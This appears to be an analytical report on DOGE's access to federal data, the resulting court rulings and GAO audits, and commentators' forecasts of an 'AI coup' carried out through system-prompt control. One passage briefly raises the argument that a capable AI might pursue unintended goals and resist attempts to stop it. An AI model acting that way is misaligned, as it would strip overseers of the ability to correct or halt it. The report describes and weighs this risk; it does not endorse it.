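- On 3 March a DOGE team member sent Homeland Security a password-protected file with the names and addresses of about 1,000 people. The agency has not been able to open the file to check what was in it.
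- From 7 to 17 March DOGE staff shared data through an outside server that the agency had not approved. The agency does not know what they shared or whether the data is still there.
- On the morning of 24 March one DOGE staffer was still searching the master database of Social Security numbers. Officials told the court that day that all access had ended.
- Also on 24 March, a DOGE staffer signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a political group that wanted to "overturn election results in certain States". The agency has seen no evidence that the group received any data.

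The agency referred two employees to a federal watchdog over possible violations of the Hatch Act, which bars federal employees from using their jobs for political activity.

These admissions confirm the committee's warning about insiders better than anything else in the record. The agency gave DOGE's staff access to look for fraud and wasteful payments, and some of them then used it for other things. The admissions also partly support Borges's account of the days after the March order, but they do not confirm his more alarming allegation about the cloud server, which concerns events three months later.

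On 10 April 2026 the full Fourth Circuit still vacated the injunction, holding that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to suffer irreparable harm. The judges relied on the evidence the lower court had when it issued the order, as Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026) explains, and the admissions came nine months after the order. The plaintiffs had to show harm early, but the evidence was in the government's own files, and the agency found it only when it reviewed records it had obtained in or after October 2025. The decision is therefore weak evidence of whether DOGE had misused the data.

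### The ruling against OPM

Federal workers and their unions had more success against OPM. They sued in February 2025, and in June Judge Denise Cote, in New York, blocked DOGE's access to the agency's records, which cover tens of millions of current and former federal workers and job applicants. On 20 October 2026 she ruled that OPM had broken the Privacy Act by disclosing the records and by failing to protect them, according to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026). SC Media's *Federal judge rules OPM access for DOGE personnel was unlawful* (2026) reported that OPM had given 20 people administrator-level permissions without the required privacy training.

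The government argued that these people were OPM employees who needed the access to modernize the agency. Cote found no evidence that OPM had let them in for that reason. Earlier modernization projects had been done without personal records, and the government never explained why this one needed them. This is a good answer to Richardson. DOGE's staff may have needed to explore the systems before they knew what to fix, but they could have studied how the systems worked without access to people's medical files and bank details.

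The government mostly argued that the case no longer mattered. Its lawyers said that no DOGE agent could still reach the plaintiffs' records, and that OPM had found no evidence that anyone had extracted or improperly shared them. They added that OPM had tightened its procedures and that DOGE had expired. Rogelberg quotes Cote as saying that the defendants "barely defend" the legality of what OPM did. Cote wrote that the end of DOGE's temporary organization "narrows, but does not eliminate" the possibility of it happening again, and that OPM seemed to have timed its new procedures to fit the court's deadlines, according to Alder (2026), in *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules*.

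Cote ruled for the government on a separate claim that DOGE had acted beyond its legal authority, and she has not yet decided on a remedy. The plaintiffs want the court to order the deletion of any copies that DOGE agents still have, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026). If OPM is right that nobody extracted the data, there may be nothing to delete. Trujillo, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, accepts in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (2026) that many DOGE agents have left and that OPM has withdrawn their access, but he still wants the agency to "clean up the cybersecurity mess it created".

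Cote's ruling applies only to OPM. In a similar case about the Departments of Labor and of Health and Human Services, Judge John Bates declined in March 2026 to rule for either side. According to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status*, it was still in dispute whether the DOGE staff there were the agencies' employees. Cote's ruling is still the strongest finding against DOGE's use of data so far, because she decided, after 20 months of litigation, whether OPM had broken the law. The Fourth Circuit judges had considered only whether to restrict DOGE while the litigation continued.

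### What auditors could and could not see

GAO tried to find out how widespread such problems were. Its auditors spent 18 months asking six agencies which systems their DOGE teams could use and how the agencies had protected them. GAO published the results on 29 September 2026 in *Congress and the Public Lack Assurance That Systems and Data Were Protected*. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the Department of Education and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that their teams had access to more than 23 systems in total. The systems held sensitive information, including personal data, but GAO couldn't tell whether team members could read the personal data or change anything. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not answer.

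Only the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Education Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission gave any evidence of security controls, and that evidence was limited. The consumer bureau showed that six team members had received a privacy briefing and four had completed security training, but gave no evidence that the rest had. The Education Department produced signed rules of behaviour for five of its six team members.

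Three of the agencies cited lawsuits or the nature of the information as reasons for withholding it from GAO, according to Bracken (2026) in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices*. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's lawyer said GAO could not audit it at the request of a committee's senior opposition member, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau complained of "an undue burden". GAO replied that it had a legal right to the information and routinely obtained the same kind in other audits.

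GAO's audit found that most of these agencies cannot or will not show that they followed their own rules. A missing training record does not prove that anyone misused data, and GAO did not say that it did. At the National Labor Relations Board, GAO found that the staff on loan from DOGE did not access any IT systems between 16 April and 25 July 2025. But a whistleblower there had alleged that DOGE took data in March, before that period, and GAO says the board's inspector general is investigating.

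None of these courts or auditors has found the mass leak that some critics predicted. ProPublica, which interviewed more than 35 current and former Social Security officials and staff, concluded that DOGE's time at the agency was more of a missed opportunity than the "looming armageddon" some Democrats had warned of. But some of the evidence needed to rule out a leak may never have existed. The Treasury had bureau staff bring up payment data on their own screens for a second DOGE employee to see. This kind of access isn't logged under the viewer's name, so the bureau cannot give GAO a full list of the systems that employee saw.

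## Who is accountable when officials rely on AI, and what did contributors propose?

Officials who act on an AI system's advice are still legally responsible for what they do. A federal judge confirmed this in May 2026, after the government tried to blame ChatGPT for how it had chosen which humanities grants to cancel. Eryk Salvaggio had correctly warned since February 2025 that officials would use AI as an excuse. The courts have been slow to resist, but they have resisted more than he assumed. Most of the remedies Tech Policy Press contributors proposed depend on disclosure and independent checks, which do little good when an administration ignores them.

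### The "AI coup"

In *Anatomy of an AI Coup*, Salvaggio described a takeover without soldiers that goes "cubicle by cubicle" through federal offices. He thinks it is a myth that a bureaucracy is worth only the services and information it produces. In a democracy, people also have to debate and agree on what it should do, and software that turns out the same documents does not replace that. The coup he feared has five steps:

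1. Leaders say that AI can do civil servants' work, so people stop arguing about whether the work should go and start arguing about how AI would do it.
2. The leaders remove the staff.
3. The staff take with them their knowledge of how the agency works and what it is for.
4. Whoever runs the AI system can now redirect the agency by rewriting the system prompt, the hidden standing instructions that steer a language model's answers.
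5. The system fails, and the agency turns to the companies that understand it, which get more contracts.

Even if AI works poorly, it only has to look like "a plausible competitor to human decision-making" until the staff are gone for any of this to happen. After that, its failures help the companies, because nobody is left who can do the job without it.

A better model would therefore not resolve Salvaggio's objection, because the staff would still be gone and the system's owner would still be in control. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted a Pentagon official, Jacob Glassman, whose short-staffed team had used the department's AI tool to write a report for Congress and called it their best in five years. That is some evidence against Ben Green's doubts about whether AI can do the work, but it doesn't address Salvaggio's main question of who controls what the system produces.

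He advised readers not to base arguments on the technical limits of particular systems, because companies keep raising expectations. This was good advice, given how fast AI improved, but he did not always follow it. He called it a "delusion" that word prediction yields meaningful inferences about the world, and he predicted a crisis because he thought no AI system was fit to govern.

Salvaggio admits that much of his account "assumes a passive public, a compliant bureaucracy, and a do-nothing Congress". He also assumes that operating in a legal grey area prevents courts from intervening. Leaders can make claims about AI without anyone's help, but Congress sets agencies' budgets and duties, and courts can block dismissals and restore grants. A company keeps control only until its contract is cancelled, and Congress and voters can stop it from profiting from failure. The loss of knowledge is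 the hardest to reverse, because a court can give people their jobs back but can't make them return.

### The forecast against events

Mass firings and resignations shrank the federal workforce by about 250,000, according to the Brookings commentary *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026). Many of the government's newest AI specialists were still on probation, which made them easy to dismiss. The GSA also lost 18F, its small digital services agency. In *What Did Civic Tech Learn in the Last Decade?*, Vinton, a leader in the civic technology movement, writes that the teams behind simpler tax filing and faster benefits "have been or are being dismantled".

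AI seems to have played a smaller part in these cuts than Salvaggio thought. Thomas Shedd presented automation as a way to cope with cuts already under way, and agencies dismissed staff before they had a chatbot that looked able to replace them. They would probably have dismissed most of the same people without a chatbot.

It is less clear that control has passed to technology companies. Contractors were involved in 72% of the AI uses that agencies had fully deployed and described in enough detail, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). But agencies gave no such details for most of their AI uses, and they relied on contractors for technology long before DOGE. The government has also acted against a supplier, which is hard to explain if its AI suppliers control it. The Pentagon designated the AI developer Anthropic a "supply chain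 risk", a first for a US company, in a dispute that was partly about surveillance and the use of autonomous AI in war.

Salvaggio also predicted "an AI-driven national crisis". He thought the best case might be a data breach that exposed government systems to an adversary, and the worst a false output about essential data that set off fatal failures elsewhere. He expected politicians of both parties to respond by backing more spending on US AI companies, as they had when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap language model. No automated federal agency had caused such a crisis by early December 2026. The known failures are smaller, such as the contract program at the Department of Veterans Affairs, and nobody has shown that they brought their makers new business. The forecast could still come true, but it is hard to test because Salvaggio set no deadline.

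He said the first sign of a completed coup would be an automated system taking over Congress's power to decide what the government funds. The closest case was in April 2025, when the National Endowment for the Humanities cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Congress had appropriated the money and told the endowment's chair to take advice from a council of private citizens before awarding it. Judge McMahon (2026) ruled in May 2026, in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, that DOGE officials had decided which grants to end "without any statutory authority". She also found that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection.

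DOGE had used ChatGPT to help sort the grants, so this looks much like what Salvaggio described. But people made the decisions, and a court ruled against them 13 months after the cancellations, too late for many of the projects to go on as planned. One grantee, Elizabeth Kadetsky, said her $60,000 award for a book about a temple theft had required her to take a year's leave from her university.

### Do warnings of catastrophe help AI companies?

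Salvaggio thought technology companies would benefit from a crisis partly because some of their leaders had warned that AI could destroy humanity, a danger he called a "myth". He borrowed an argument from Langdon Winner, who wrote that the atomic bomb "must be authoritarian" in its internal organization because it needs a strict chain of command, closed to outside influence. Winner thought that even the perception of danger could spread this rigidity into society. Salvaggio argued that if legislators see AI in the same way, they will leave it to Silicon Valley's "technical elite".

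Companies can profit from warning of a real risk, as sunscreen makers do with skin cancer. To show that the danger from AI is a myth, Salvaggio would have to rebut the argument that a very capable system might pursue goals its makers did not intend and resist their attempts to stop it. He answered that these systems only combine words. That answer was weak even in early 2025, when models could already write working software, and it is weaker now that they carry out long tasks on their own.

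Winner's argument is more useful as a warning about remedies. A government that responds to the danger by secretly handing AI to a few companies would make abuse easier, whether or not the danger is real. But fear of AI can also lead people to demand public rules. Brookings suggests that a public worried about catastrophe is unlikely to trust the government's assurances about a new automated system without binding laws, which is nearly the opposite of what Salvaggio expected. This is Brookings's reasoning, not a survey result, though it cites Pew's finding that about half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% four years earlier.

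Officials could use AI against citizens, and an AI system could do something nobody ordered. Many of the same precautions help with both risks, such as recording what a system did, limiting what it can access and letting outsiders test it. Firing the people who would notice a mistake makes both risks worse.

### Blaming the tool

On 4 June 2025, five days after Musk's farewell press conference, Salvaggio called language models "pretext generators" in *Musk, AI, and the Weaponization of 'Administrative Error'*. He argued that the administration could attribute any controversial result to an "administrative", "programming" or "formatting" error, and so blame its tools instead of its decision to use them.

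His best example is Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. It had begun answering questions about subjects such as baseball with claims of a white genocide in South Africa. The company said that someone had changed the system prompt in violation of its policies, and that nobody could now change it "without review". A few days later, Grok's answers included Holocaust denial, which xAI attributed to a programming error.

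As Salvaggio pointed out, anyone who controls a model can change its prompt at any time, and outsiders find out only if they notice or the company tells them. People noticed this change because it was so clumsy. A small change to how a model ranks benefit claims would be much harder to spot.

This weakness is real, and it mattered to the government because Palantir, a major federal contractor, had agreed to add Grok to its platform. But Salvaggio goes too far when he says that relying on any corporate model hands power to the company. An agency that runs a model on its own machines, as DOGE did with Meta's Llama 2, can write the prompt itself, and the company can't change it. The agency's officials could still change it in secret. In either case, an inspector with a dated copy of every prompt could catch much of the abuse, though not bias that came from training.

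His other cases are less informative about AI. A health report from Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s commission cited sources that did not exist, which officials dismissed as "formatting errors". Salvaggio plausibly inferred from the invented citations that a language model had helped write the report. The administration also attributed its deportation of Kilmar Abrego Garcia to an "administrative error" and said at the time that it had no authority to correct it. Salvaggio gives no evidence that AI had any part in the deportation, and officials were able to use errors as an excuse long before chatbots existed.

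None of these cases shows a plan either. Salvaggio writes that DOGE's purpose was to "strip bureaucracy of its last traces of humanity" and calls the deportation case "an intentional weaponization of error", but haste and indifference would explain the same events about as well. When Hendrix put the idea to him, Green said AI was making "the implementation of austerity more efficient" while giving officials "a little bit of cover". That claim is easier to defend, because officials can take advantage of the cover without having planned it.

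The humanities case is the best test of whether officials can blame AI for their decisions. According to SDNY Blog's *"The Devil Made Me Do It" Defense Rejected*, DOGE gave ChatGPT brief grant descriptions and asked whether each project related to diversity, equity and inclusion. The government's lawyers suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon compared this to Flip Wilson's comic character Geraldine Jones, who would say the devil made her do it. "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument," she wrote. DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, and nobody had meaningfully reviewed whether the answers made sense.

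Salvaggio was therefore right that the government would blame the tool, but this judge did not accept that excuse. The excuse may work better on people who can't sue. The plaintiffs in this case included three national scholarly associations and the Authors Guild, but someone who loses a benefit because of a model's mistake may never learn that a model was involved.

### The fight over DOGE's records

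McMahon could trace the decisions because she had DOGE's emails and spreadsheets and officials' sworn testimony. The public has no such access, and a case now before the Supreme Court could affect whether it ever will.

Four days after Trump created DOGE, the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) requested DOGE's records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act covers federal agencies, but not White House units whose "sole function is to advise and assist the President". The government says DOGE is such a unit, but CREW says it wielded "enormous independent authority". A district judge let CREW gather evidence for its claim.

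On 6 June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside an appeals court decision that had left the judge's order in place (*Order List*, 2025). CREW dropped its request for DOGE's recommendations to agencies, and the appeals court allowed the rest, including sworn questioning of DOGE's acting administrator, Amy Gleason. Kunzelman (2026) reports in *Supreme Court agrees to hear watchdog lawsuit seeking records* that the Court agreed on 13 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal.

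The justices might not decide whether DOGE's records are public. The government's lawyers, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026), ask in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* how much evidence a court may demand to determine whether DOGE is an agency. They argue that Trump's orders alone define its powers, and that CREW would otherwise get much of what it wants before any court has held that the Act applies. The second point is fair, but if courts could look only at the written orders, it would be very hard to expose an office that exceeded its powers.

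McMahon's finding that DOGE officials did exceed them helps CREW but doesn't settle the matter, because Nate Cavanaugh and Justin Fox, two of the DOGE officials sued in the humanities case, also worked for the GSA. The government could say they were acting for the GSA.

DOGE's records could stay closed until at least 2034 if the government wins the wider argument, according to American Oversight's *Everything We Know About DOGE (And Why We Don’t Know More)*. The group, which is suing for the records, says some of them may not survive because the administration considers the law on preserving presidential records unconstitutional. Records of the DOGE teams inside agencies should be easier to get, since the government itself says those teams work under their agencies' authority.

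### Keep the technology, change who controls it

Gordon and Kleiman want to use AI to distribute power. They argue that governments have long had a monopoly on information, and that AI can break it by turning huge amounts of data into plain language. They model this on 311, the service that lets residents of most large US cities report potholes and broken streetlights. In Michigan, a tool called Talk to the City summarized conversations with formerly incarcerated people about the trouble they had getting services. In the Dorchester area of Boston, residents are combining years of community meeting transcripts with crime data to make a chatbot that they will own.

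These are good uses of AI, but they are local and depend on data that a city is willing to share. They would help residents argue with city planners, but would not have stopped DOGE from reading personnel files. Gordon and Kleiman are fellows of RethinkAI, the collective supporting the Dorchester project, so they are not neutral judges of it.

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier distinguish AI from the people who use it. They suggest that officials with better aims could use it to translate government services or to do a first review of disability claims. They say 30,000 people die each year waiting in the disability backlog. They want each use of AI to come with a detailed public disclosure, as in Canada, and to follow ethical rules backed by law and enforced by independent inspectors.

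Salvaggio's point about system prompts partly counters this, because an agency that rents a model can't fully separate it from the company that runs it, though it can choose another company or run its own model. Sanders and Schneier raise a greater difficulty themselves. The government already had privacy rules and inspectors general, but DOGE avoided the rules and Trump fired inspectors. They therefore also call for electing better leaders, which is probably necessary but offers little protection against bad ones.

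### The states and the agencies after DOGE

Maddy Dwyer directed her advice to state governments, many of which set out to copy DOGE. She told Hendrix that 29 states had attempted efficiency programs by September 2025 and 16 had enacted them. Eleven of the 29 addressed data and technology, and five of those explicitly called for AI. Wisconsin's GOAT committee was to explore how AI could improve administration and where to cut funding.

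She drew five warning signs from DOGE's record:

- secrecy about who works for the program and what data they can reach
- breaches of privacy law, which at least 16 lawsuits had alleged against DOGE
- lax security
- use of personal data for purposes beyond finding fraud and waste, such as immigration enforcement
- use of AI that nobody has shown to work for the task

Secrecy is the most important of these because it hides the other four. Dwyer's last sign and Green's proposed test lead to much the same remedy, which is to check that a tool suits the job before using it. But Dwyer also doubted that states have the money to train employees to supervise AI properly.

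Others see the state programs differently. The Economic Policy Institute's *At least 26 states have launched their own version of DOGE* treats them as an old right-wing project under a new name, while Dwyer found them in both Republican and Democratic states. The Council of State Governments' *State-Level Efforts to Replicate Departments of Government Efficiency (DOGE)* is more favourable and cites savings in Iowa and Texas. Tech Policy Press' *DOGE Should Look to States for How to Implement Effective AI* recommended that DOGE learn from states that already used AI responsibly. A state program could fit any of these descriptions, and it is hard to tell which from its name.

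Brookings credits DOGE with identifying real obstacles, including data that agencies couldn't easily share, convoluted rules and slow hiring. But it argues that DOGE may have made AI harder to adopt. Employees who heard about AI and job cuts together had good reason to stall, and the misuse of data made agencies warier of sharing it.

Brookings's own later figures make this hard to prove. In April 2026 it counted more than 3,600 reported uses of AI across 41 agencies in 2025, 69% more than the year before, not including DOGE's. Adoption did not stall, though it might have grown faster without DOGE, and clearer reporting rules explain some of the rise.

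Agencies must describe the testing, monitoring and appeals for any "high-impact" use of AI, but more than 85% of the high-impact uses they had deployed in 2025 lacked some of this information. The Trump administration also narrowed the category from AI that "significantly" influenced a decision, the standard under Biden, to AI that is the "principal basis" for one. Agencies downgraded 32 uses after the change, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. The requirements might not apply to a program that only suggests which contracts to cancel and leaves an official to approve the list.
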